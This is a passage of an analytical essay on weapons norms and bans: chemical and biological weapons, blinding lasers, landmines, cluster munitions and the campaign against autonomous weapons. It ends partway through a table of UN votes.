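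Sceptics about framing would predict roughly this, but students of the norm argue that its early supporters never meant it to protect everyone. According to War on the Rocks, European governments stayed silent when Spain used mustard gas in Morocco in the 1920s, and the leading members of the League of Nations did nothing to punish Italy for gassing Ethiopians in the 1930s. Winston Churchill had written of using gas against "uncivilised tribes", although he was thinking partly of gases that would not kill. Price sees the taboo as a mark of conduct between countries that considered one another civilised.

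Both accounts therefore predict gas attacks on people who cannot retaliate. A better test is a government that refused to use gas when it could have done so safely and to its advantage, but there are too few such cases for statistics to help much. Allison and Herzog showed that the data cannot yet separate the norm's effect from those of other factors, not that the norm was useless.

### Nixon and the cheap weapon

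Meselson spent the summer of 1963 at the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in Washington. He visited Fort Detrick, the Army's centre for biological weapons, where a colonel showed him a seven-storey building with false windows. The colonel explained that the Army made anthrax spores inside because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

Meselson thought the best reason for the United States to stop developing biological weapons was that its work would show other countries how to kill on the scale of nuclear weapons for much less money. The United States could afford nuclear weapons, and most countries could not. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he said at the age of 94, in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*.

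In his Senate testimony, Meselson argued that germ weapons would add nothing to American strength. Victims would take days to fall ill and the attack would not damage any missiles, so the attacked country would have time to retaliate with its whole nuclear force. The effects were also unpredictable, since nobody could be sure how bacteria would behave in the air or in human lungs. But germ weapons might still appeal to a poor country without nuclear weapons. He concluded that the United States would be much less safe if people came to see these weapons as ordinary.

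Meselson's argument was strategic, but it concerned proliferation more than crisis stability. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the hearing, asked whether chemical and biological weapons would strengthen deterrence by making American retaliation more terrible. His question followed Schelling's reasoning about "inhumane" weapons, which can punish an attacker but cannot disarm one. Meselson answered that nuclear weapons already deterred reliably, and that stockpiling biological weapons would encourage others to do the same.

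Meselson was also unusually well placed to make his case, because Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was a friend from Harvard. They ran into each other at Boston airport after Nixon's election, and Kissinger asked him what to do about "your thing". Meselson sent him papers, along with Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*, about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger later told him that the novel had made a big impression on the president.

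Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for the formal review in 1969. Summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that officials worked on it for months, including Morton Halperin, Schelling's co-author on arms control, who was then on Kissinger's staff. On 25 November Nixon gave up biological weapons entirely, even for retaliation, and limited biological research to defence. He also renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals but kept the American chemical arsenal.

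Nixon publicly justified giving up biological weapons by saying they could have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". This sounds partly humanitarian, but he also had other reasons to act. His government was under heavy criticism for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. In March 1968, nerve gas from an Army test in Utah had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep. Giving up biological weapons let him answer some of this criticism without changing how American troops fought in Vietnam.

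The armed forces also had little use for the weapons. Meselson recalled that Fort Detrick had great trouble persuading any service to buy one, because commanders could not work out how many aircraft an attack would need. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still disliked giving anything up, but their war plans did not depend on these weapons.

There is some dispute about whether biological weapons were useless. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American programme, states that secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a mass scale. The reviewer suggests that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon's announcement was meant to mislead other countries into thinking biological weapons were not worth pursuing. If that is right, Meselson's point about imitation mattered more to the decision than the weapons'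 military weakness.

The decision on toxins, the poisons that living things make, had a different basis. Nixon had not mentioned them in November, and officials disagreed about whether the Army could keep toxins made chemically in a laboratory. Kissinger's paper recommended a compromise. Meselson's paper included a section on the president's authority and credibility, which quoted a question from a *Washington Post* editorial about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. In February 1970 Nixon gave up all toxin weapons. According to Meselson, Kissinger told him that the section on authority and credibility was the only thing that had mattered to the president.

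That is one participant's memory of what another told him, but it suggests that reputation decided the smaller question. On the larger question, the strategic argument was made to people who already doubted the weapon and to a president who could gain from giving it up. This is still the clearest case of such an argument reaching a government that owned the weapon. Meselson did not need a mass movement, and he thought publicity was dangerous because it might give someone the idea of making biological weapons.

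The Soviet Union was not persuaded. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing or possessing these weapons but did not provide for inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Meselson at first found this explanation plausible, but in the 1990s he led a team that showed the anthrax had come through the air from the plant.

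Meselson had advised senators to look for policies that would make sense whatever other countries did. Nixon's renunciation was one, since Soviet cheating did not make American germ weapons any more useful. But a rival that valued the weapons more highly did not have the same reason to give them up, and the convention provided no reliable way to detect violations.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

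A ban on chemical weapons took another two decades. Iraq used gas against Iranian troops throughout much of the 1980s, and other governments did little in response. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed up to 5,000 people, most of them civilians. Photographs of dead parents holding their children gave negotiators in Geneva a humanitarian case that was hard to dismiss.

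Price describes the convention as a response to these attacks, but governments also had security reasons to want it. Iraq had shown that a middle-sized country could build a large arsenal with equipment and ingredients bought abroad. The major powers worried that their own troops would face gas in the next regional war.

The United States and the Soviet Union were meanwhile planning to destroy most of their stocks. Congress had ordered the destruction of older American munitions in 1985, and in 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and cut their arsenals to 5,000 tonnes each. The American government still wanted to keep a small reserve until every country with chemical weapons had joined a treaty. It dropped this demand in May 1991, after winning the Gulf War without using chemical weapons, and promised to give up the right to retaliate with them once the treaty took effect.

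The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. It banned possession as well as use and, unlike the biological convention, set up a system to verify compliance, run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, and any member can demand a surprise inspection of another.

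Chemical companies helped make inspection possible. They had opposed the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but after Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*, they wanted to improve their reputation. Meselson told Statecraft that Monsanto and DuPont each lent an employee to the negotiations. These specialists helped decide what inspectors could see and sample, and made sure the rules would not seriously harm the industry.

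A later attempt to add inspections to the biological convention failed. Meselson partly blames the drug manufacturers' association, which assumed that its members would object. But the head of Merck, one of the largest drug companies, told him that Merck would have welcomed inspectors.

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect. Supporters mostly appealed to American interests. They said the United States was already destroying its own chemical weapons and the treaty would make other countries do the same. Retired generals said it would protect American troops. Chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, because members would have to restrict trade with non-members.

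Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention, led by Senator Jesse Helms, argued that inspectors could not detect cheating and that the most dangerous governments would never join. President Clinton won over some doubters by accepting 28 conditions and promising to withdraw the United States if the treaty helped chemical weapons spread.

Almost nobody defended gas itself. In 1926 its supporters had told the Senate that it was a humane weapon the country needed, but by 1997 opponents of the treaty were complaining that the treaty would not get rid of gas effectively. This is good evidence that the stigma had grown. By then the taboo had "increasingly served as its own rationale", as Price put it in a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*. Senators who agreed that the weapon was wrong still had to decide whether the treaty was useful,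 and the arguments about security and trade addressed that question.

### Syria and after

In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburbs of Damascus and killed about 1,400 people, according to the American government. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", and he threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to disarm Syria, and Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Syria Hasn't Degraded Deterrence and Nonproliferation Regimes* (Mauroni, 2016) reports that the operation led to the destruction of 1,380 metric tons of chemicals.

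Price argued that the sarin attack had strengthened the taboo. Both sides in the war denied using gas, which suggests that they saw it as shameful. Critics thought it strange that other governments had done little while conventional weapons killed 100,000 people, yet acted after the sarin attack. In *Chemical weapons in Syria*, de Bruijne and van der Meer (2018) also observed that chemical attacks received the most media attention, although they were neither the most common nor the deadliest. Price replied that he did not think gas was necessarily worse than other ways to die, but that a limit governments were willing to enforce was worth keeping.

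Syria's chemical disarmament depended on both stigma and force. Assad valued the weapons, partly as a deterrent to Israel, and gave them up only under the threat of American missiles and pressure from Russia. He also kept some back. UN and OPCW investigators blamed his forces for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the OPCW later blamed them for a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. The United States bombed Syrian targets after each attack, with British and French help in 2018. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in to look for what he had hidden.

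The destruction of the world's declared chemical stocks was more successful. Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished, and the United States destroyed its last munitions in July 2023. By then, members had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under inspection. The INF Treaty abolished one category of missile, but no treaty has led the main nuclear powers to give up nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons were easier to abolish because the countries with the largest stocks had found other ways to fight, as the low-utility account would predict. However, the convention committed those countries to finish destroying their stocks, which was expensive and took decades.

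Small quantities are harder to control. In 2017 assassins used the nerve agent VX to kill the half-brother of North Korea's leader at an airport in Malaysia. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with another nerve agent in March 2018, less than six months after Russia said it had destroyed its chemical weapons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) cites Syria, Russia and North Korea as evidence that the norm is weakening and enforcement is inconsistent. *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat*, from the American research organisation CSIS, attributes restraint to taboo, deterrence and lack of military benefit, and warns that use has been growing since 2012.

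The war in Ukraine has revived the argument about tear gas. The 1993 convention lets police use it but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of breaking this rule and of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denied it. That November the OPCW reported that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, the tear gas American forces used in Vietnam, but the OPCW did not say who was responsible. Ukrainian officials say that Russian troops use gas to drive soldiers into the open, where drones and artillery can kill them.

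## Comparative evidence: blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Bans on three other weapons came much faster than the ban on gas. Governments prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The campaigners' main argument against all three was the injuries they cause. Later campaigns, including ICAN's against nuclear weapons, borrowed these campaigners' methods.

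Rosert and Sauer compared the laser and landmine campaigns to find out what had worked. They chose these two because diplomats and activists often cite them in debates about autonomous weapons. Both campaigns also ended in a ban, although the weapons and negotiations were very different. For each campaign, Rosert and Sauer examined how campaigners described the issue, which actors they recruited or put under pressure, and which institution they negotiated in.

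Two successful campaigns cannot show that their shared features caused the success, because failed campaigns may have had the same features. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that they cannot rank their three components or say which combination would be enough. The differences between the two campaigns are more useful because they show which features a campaign can succeed without.

### Blinding lasers

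From the mid-1960s, armed forces in about thirty countries took an interest in lasers. A laser beam is silent, travels at the speed of light and needs no ammunition. Most military lasers measured distances or guided bombs. But a laser could also disable a tank by destroying its optical sensors, and the same beam could blind the crew.

Diplomats discussed lasers in the 1970s as one of several "future weapons" but made no progress, because napalm was already burning people and seemed more urgent. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland tried again, treating blinding as a separate issue. Everyone could imagine that injury, even though the weapon was still unfamiliar.

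Supporters of a ban had to answer the claim that blinding a soldier is better than killing him, which resembles the old defence of gas as a humane weapon. They replied that neither surgery nor a prosthesis could undo the damage, and that sight provides 80 to 90 per cent of a person's sensory stimulation. They also warned of the cost of caring for blind veterans. Rosert and Sauer call the laser ban the only contemporary weapons ban intended to protect combatants from unnecessary suffering. The focus on soldiers probably made it easier to persuade defence ministries, whose own troops would be among the blinded.

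The International Committee of the Red Cross took up the issue of blinding lasers in 1989 and relied on expertise rather than public shaming. By 1991 it had held four meetings where specialists discussed the weapon's technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects and supported a ban. Human Rights Watch also drew attention to the subject, but there was no mass movement. Also in 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other to refrain from "dangerous military activities", including the use of blinding lasers.

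Negotiators met in Vienna in 1995 at a review conference of the CCW, where any single government could have blocked an agreement. The United States had opposed a ban, but it adopted a national policy against using blinding lasers and became a leading supporter. It insisted that the ban cover only weapons designed to blind people permanently, so that accidental injuries from other lasers would not violate it. Britain also wanted this narrow text, while France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever device an army used. The American position prevailed in a closed meeting, and the conference adopted the ban that October as the CCW's fourth protocol.

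Rosert and Sauer credit the Red Cross's patient teaching with creating a general consensus against blinding lasers. The order of events supports them, since the expert meetings came before the United States changed its position. But the final text let armies keep the lasers they used most, including those for range-finding and guiding bombs. The American government agreed to a ban that required it to give up little, as sceptics about framing would expect, and the evidence does not show whether it would have accepted a stricter one.

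### Landmines

Landmines were harder to restrict because armies already used them worldwide. Critics had called them barbarous and cowardly in the nineteenth century, but people gradually accepted them. By the time the campaign began, officers regarded mines as indispensable for protecting troops and borders, and few people thought them worse than other weapons.

The campaign against landmines began with data from field hospitals, published by the Red Cross, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, which showed for the first time how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries. Photographs showed individual victims who had lost limbs. The campaign also publicised the cost of clearing mines, the fields that farmers could not use and the difficulty survivors had in earning a living. It compared mines to weapons of mass destruction because they threatened large numbers of people,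 killed indiscriminately and escaped their users' control. The comparison, if correct, meant that governments should abolish mines rather than regulate them.

Campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims, although Rosert and Sauer note that some data contradicted this. More recent figures are closer to the campaign's claim. Civilians made up 84 per cent of recorded casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

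The landmine campaign also challenged the weapon's military usefulness, though people often describe it as a purely humanitarian success. Supporters of a ban cited studies which found that mines had limited offensive value and almost no effect on who won a war. A defence ministry could accept this argument even if it had little concern for the victims. The argument was well timed because the Cold War had just ended and few European governments expected an invasion.

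More than a thousand organisations joined the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which began in 1992. It published lists that praised some governments and shamed others, and Princess Diana brought it wide publicity. The Red Cross also joined, the first time it had taken an active part in a public advocacy campaign. Before there was a treaty, the United States suspended exports of mines and Belgium became the first country to ban them at home.

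The CCW's review conference nevertheless restricted landmines rather than banning them, with different rules for "dumb" mines and for "smart" ones that deactivate themselves. In 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, therefore launched separate negotiations, known as the Ottawa process. Only governments that supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority if they failed to agree. China, India and Russia did not take part. The United States did, but it tried to weaken the treaty and then refused to sign. The other governments finished the treaty in 14 months.

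The same American government had very different influence under the two procedures in the same decade. In the CCW, it was able to narrow the laser ban to a text it liked, which it then supported. In the Ottawa process, the other governments could outvote it, so they got a stronger treaty without the United States. The laser campaign drew far less public pressure than the landmine campaign, so a ban evidently does not require a mass movement, at least when few armies have the weapon yet. Both campaigns could point to a simple, recognisable injury and had the support of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. Rosert and Sauer doubt that campaigners can reuse this approach against autonomous weapons, which cause no distinctive injury.

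Leaving the CCW was also less risky than it may seem. Rosert and Sauer point out that broad agreement on a landmine ban had emerged before the talks moved, and that Canada was ready to lead. Leaving would be riskier for a campaign that had neither.

### Cluster munitions

Campaigners against cluster munitions likened unexploded bomblets to landmines and argued that the bomblets slow a country's recovery after a war. When talks in the CCW stalled in 2006, only 25 states supported a Swedish declaration on cluster munitions, far fewer than had supported a landmine ban at the same stage. Norway still invited governments to Oslo to negotiate separately. Several European middle powers already supported Norway, and others followed. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

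The success in Oslo suggests that a campaign can move outside the CCW with few supporters if some of them are influential. The Convention on Cluster Munitions also owed a good deal to the Mine Ban Treaty, because the two campaigns shared many of the same people and arguments. The clearance charity MAG describes the convention as inspired by the earlier treaty. It is therefore weaker evidence for the humanitarian model than an independent success would be.

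### Did the bans make other weapons respectable?

Cooper (2011), in *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization*, argued that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns succeeded because their message suited powerful governments, whereas most accounts of these treaties credit campaigners with forcing concern for ordinary people on reluctant governments. After the Cold War, Western governments justified military interventions as humanitarian and their new high-tech weapons as precise. A campaign against crude, indiscriminate weapons fitted this language well because it implied that guided missiles were the civilised alternative.

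Cooper also thought the campaigns had a drawback. While governments and activists concentrated on mines, cluster munitions and small arms, they came to treat the trade in major weapons, such as aircraft and tanks, as less of a security problem. On this view, humanitarian framing works best against weapons that are marginal to the strongest armies, and each success makes the rest of their arsenals look more legitimate.

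One reply is that the Mine Ban Treaty changed the conduct of states that never joined it. Rosert and Sauer cite the political scientist Adam Bower, who credited the treaty with a "social power" that leads even non-members to comply. The United States is the best example. It said it still needed mines in Korea, but according to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, it produced no new ones and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It sent none abroad until 2024, when President Biden supplied some to Ukraine, and it spent more than any other country on clearing minefields in other countries.

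This answers only part of Cooper's criticism, because it shows that a ban can restrain a great power that has not accepted it, but not that the ban left the reputation of bombs and missiles unchanged. The restraint was also fairly easy, since American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan spent much of their time on patrol, where mines would have hindered them. It also depended on who was president. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled Biden's restrictions and allowed commanders to decide where to use "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty also bans.

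### The withdrawals of 2025

Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave several members of these treaties a reason to want the weapons back. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so. On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty. They said security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that they had to consider "all measures to strengthen deterrence and defense capabilities", as quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Poland, Baltics to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*. Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that Finland intended to leave the treaty too.

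The ministers hoped that minefields would deter Russia from invading by making any advance slow and heavy in losses. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, had told Reuters that Russia's "mass use of infantry" in Ukraine was a reason to reconsider mines, according to South Asia Times' *Poland and Baltic States to Dump Landmines Treaty Citing Russian Threat*. Campaigners in the 1990s had cited studies showing that mines hardly affected the outcome of wars, but governments on Russia's border were now watching a war in which both armies relied on them.

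The two framings conflict sharply over landmines. A mine buried in a country's own soil cannot be used to attack another country's territory, so it gives neither side a reason to strike first. Someone concerned only with crisis stability would have little objection to a Finnish minefield. The humanitarian objection is that a mine can kill a Finnish child as easily as a Russian soldier, and may still work decades after the war.

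Humanitarian groups made that objection forcefully. In June 2025 the Cambodian landmine survivor Tun Channereth handed the treaty's president an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) called the withdrawals an unnecessary risk to civilians. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the five governments to reconsider, but none did. MAG acknowledged that Russia's neighbours had legitimate fears and asked them to keep observing the treaty's norms as non-members.

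The withdrawals took effect six months after each country gave notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not allow a country to withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not permit suspension either. They responded more mildly to the five withdrawals, expressing "regret" at their meeting that December. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak.

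Low military utility explains much of this pattern. The five countries gave up mines when an invasion seemed unlikely and wanted them again when it seemed possible, while members far from Russia stayed. Stigma was too weak to keep the five in the treaty, even though the ban had been in force for more than 25 years and was widely considered one of the most successful arms treaties. But they left openly and with notice, which suggests they still took the legal obligation seriously.

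Norway and Lebanon fit this explanation less well. Norway also borders Russia but has remained a member, and Lebanon, which was at war with Israel in 2024, has since joined. A serious threat evidently makes leaving more likely but not inevitable, and governments facing similar dangers can disagree about whether mines are worth their human cost.

Finland has gone furthest in using its new freedom to acquire mines. In October 2026 it announced plans to buy a million Finnish-made anti-personnel mines for €100 million (Militarnyi, *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million*, 2026). At about €100 each, they are a cheap deterrent. The campaigner Iain Overton objected in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress* (2026) that the purchase would endanger civilians and erode international protections.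 Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines.

The treaty had 162 members in late 2026, only four fewer than a year earlier. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five European withdrawals cannot have caused it, since the earliest took effect four days before the end of 2025. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had 1,891 of the casualties. Another 1,602 were in Syria, where, after the Assad government fell, people were returning to homes and fields that still contained explosives.

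## Negotiating records: autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 several veterans of the landmine campaign began campaigning against autonomous weapons, which had hardly hurt anyone yet. They had no hospital data or photographs of victims to show governments, so they had to describe a future harm, which they did in three ways over the next fourteen years. Diplomats at the CCW in Geneva have discussed these weapons since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty, and their discussions provide a long record of how governments responded.

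### From civilian protection to "digital dehumanisation"

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report argued mainly that such weapons would endanger civilians. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to refrain from attacks that would do civilians excessive harm. The report gave the example of a mother running after her two children, who were playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably understand the scene, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

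In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The campaign argued that autonomous weapons could not distinguish soldiers from civilians, a legal argument that had already worked against landmines and cluster munitions. Mines will never be able to make this distinction, but software might, so the argument against autonomous weapons depends on a prediction about engineering.

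Campaigners soon added an argument from human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked in 2013 whether it would be wrong to let a machine decide to kill somebody even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Those who think it would be wrong believe that a person should weigh a life before taking it, whether a civilian's or a soldier's, so better sensors would not answer their objection. Critics reply that an artillery shell cannot weigh a life either. Supporters answer that somebody at least decided to fire the shell at that place and time, although this distinction is rather weak for a gunner who fires at map coordinates twenty kilometres away.

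By the 2020s the coalition had shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots and was campaigning against "digital dehumanisation", a phrase it used again in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The phrase refers to how a weapon's software treats a person as data, comparing their heat, shape and movement with a stored description of a target. Campaigners connect this with facial recognition, automated policing, and software that makes more mistakes about some races than others. This lets them point to people whom computers have already misjudged, which helps because they can cite few victims of autonomous weapons. But the phrase is abstract and takes much longer to explain than a child's injury from a landmine.

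### A memorable name

The words "killer robots" are simple, concrete and frightening, as a campaign message should be. Governments took up the subject at the CCW only eighteen months after *Losing Humanity* appeared, and Rosert and Sauer found that governments agreed almost unanimously that campaigners had put it on the UN's agenda. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones hunt down students. Millions of people watched it.

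The name also gave opponents an easy answer. People associate killer robots with films, so officials could say that no such machine existed and that they had no plans to build one. For years the British government defined an autonomous weapon as one able to understand "higher-level intent", a standard that no real weapon came near. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that its defence ministry promised that weapons would always be under human control, yet called the experimental Taranis drone "fully autonomous" and said it needed "almost no" input from an operator. The defence analyst Paul Scharre criticised *Slaughterbots* for assuming that nobody would find a defence against such small drones, when he thought even chicken wire would stop them.

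Campaigners also could not make the weapon seem more real by pointing to a distinctive injury, as opponents of blinding lasers had. Victims of autonomous weapons die of the same blast and bullet wounds as other people in war. The weapons have also arrived gradually. Some missile defences have long been able to fire without a human decision, and a few attack drones now can. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say armies have used drones that can strike independently in some conflicts, though not yet widely. These drones look like ordinary ones, and an outsider cannot tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target.

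### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed in 2013 that governments require "meaningful human control" over each attack. The phrase focuses discussion on the person rather than the machine, so diplomats do not have to agree on exactly where automation becomes autonomy.

The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude an operator who merely presses a button whenever a light comes on. Most versions of the standard require the operator to understand how the weapon works and to know enough about the place and the likely targets to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also limit the area and time in which the weapon can search for targets, and require that someone be able to switch it off. A commander who sends a drone to destroy tanks in empty desert for twenty minutes might meet this standard, but one who releases the same drone over a city for three days would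 not.

The American government avoids the phrase "human control". Since November 2012 a Pentagon directive has instead required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. Many governments that praise human control mean something close to the American version, so shared support for the phrase is weak evidence that governments agree on a rule.

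Many supporters of a treaty now favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. His objection to targeting people comes from the humanitarian tradition. Unpredictable weapons also trouble specialists in strategic stability, even when they attack only other machines.

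### How autonomous weapons could upset stability

Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist, made the fullest early case that autonomous weapons threaten stability. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on these weapons.

Their argument begins with proliferation. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs uranium or plutonium and a large state programme, and inspectors can watch for both. Autonomous weapons use parts that civilian companies sell cheaply. The price of the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings, for example, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Smaller states and perhaps armed groups could obtain crude versions made with little concern for the laws of war. Governments would have few points in the supply chain where export controls could stop the weapons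 from spreading.

The next danger is an arms race driven by speed. An autonomous drone can shoot while a remotely controlled one is still sending pictures to its pilot and waiting for an order. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except for tasks that require faster-than-human reactions, such as electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that America would then have to decide how to compete. Even if both sides prefer to keep people in charge, each could hand decisions to machines for fear that the other will do so first.

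If both sides remove people from the decision to fire, fighting could start or spread by accident. An air force can test its drones against each other but not against the enemy's secret software. If two swarms were patrolling near a border during a crisis, one might mistake a sudden turn or a flash of sunlight for an attack and fire. The other would fire back, and the fighting might be over before an officer on either side had read the first alert. Something similar happened on the American stock market in May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can pause trading and cancel bad trades, but the losses from an air battle could not be reversed.

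People sometimes stop such a sequence. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missile launches because its satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report and did not pass it on as a real attack.

Autonomous weapons could also increase the pressure to strike first. If a fast, stealthy swarm could destroy radars, airfields or missile launchers within minutes, a government that expected war would have reason to launch its own swarm first. Drones that threatened nuclear launchers or command posts would be especially dangerous, because the state they threatened might fear losing its means of retaliation in a conflict that had begun as a conventional one.

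This last mechanism is the least certain, because thousands of cheap drones scattered across the countryside are harder to destroy than forty aircraft at two bases. In Ukraine, drones have mostly made it difficult for either army to advance. This objection does not affect the argument about accidental escalation, which does not depend on who would gain from striking first.

The dignity and stability arguments both support human control, but they lead to different priorities. The dignity argument condemns a machine gun that guards a fence and shoots intruders without an operator, even though such a gun gives nobody a reason to start a war. A swarm that attacks only unmanned radars could be very destabilising, although it kills nobody directly.

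### The case for speed and precision

Some of the military case for autonomy is hard to dispute. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to approve each shot. Autonomous weapons also need fewer personnel, and an enemy cannot defeat them by jamming the radio link to an operator. The armies in Ukraine jam each other's drones, so engineers there have good reason to build drones that can finish an attack without an operator.

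Defenders of autonomy also argue on humanitarian grounds that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion and revenge, which machines do not feel. In Altmann and Sauer's summary of the argument, a robot has no instinct of self-preservation, so it could wait to return fire until it was sure of its target. In 2018 the United States submitted a paper to the CCW on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons. The argument resembles the old claim that gas was humane, but it might prove true in some settings, and armies could test it by comparing error rates. *Losing Humanity* had treated compassion as a protection for civilians. Removing emotion could help or harm them, depending on how often soldiers spare people out of pity and how often they kill out of panic, and nobody has good figures for either.

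Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep people involved. Software that fires too quickly can destroy friendly units before anyone intervenes, and commanders do not want weapons they cannot predict. Campaigners could build on this interest, but an officer who wants reliable weapons may be satisfied with better testing, which does not require a treaty.

### Advice to the campaign

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer concluded that the campaign was unlikely to succeed because it had copied earlier campaigns too closely. Autonomy is more abstract and complicated than landmines, and it is less clear that autonomous weapons would break the basic laws of war. Rosert and Sauer recommended changing the argument, the proposed rule and the approach to the negotiations.

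They thought campaigners should argue mainly from human dignity and rely less on the claim that machines cannot recognise civilians. They also proposed a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon. This duty could cover weapons not yet invented, and a government could accept it without giving up automatic missile defences, provided the treaty defined control sensibly.

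The remaining advice was that supporters should contest the CCW's tradition of consensus and lobby for a majority vote, rather than take the talks elsewhere as governments had done with landmines. A majority vote would stop Russia and the United States from blocking a protocol for everyone else, although it could not force a rule on them, because each CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Opponents could respond by walking out, and the CCW would then lose their participation, which is its main advantage over a separate treaty.

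The campaign has since moved closer to this advice. It now talks more about dehumanisation and pairs prohibitions with a requirement of meaningful human control. Its opponents have not softened their position, but this only partly tests the advice, since nobody has yet forced a vote in the CCW.

Another criticism is that the campaign and its allies made too many claims about security. One sentence in the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons lists an arms race, worse conflicts and humanitarian crises, miscalculation, a lower threshold for war, escalation and proliferation. That is far from a simple, concrete message. Some of the claims also seem to conflict. If the weapons cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, it is harder to believe that every army will race to build them. Both can be true, since an indiscriminate weapon may still win battles, but this takes time to explain.

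Long lists are useful in diplomacy because a government that cares about regional stability and one that cares about human rights can vote for the same text. The criticism therefore applies more to public campaigning than to UN resolutions, which few members of the public read.

### Votes at the United Nations

Austria led the effort to bring autonomous weapons before the General Assembly. Members vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in a full session. The figures below are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

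| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
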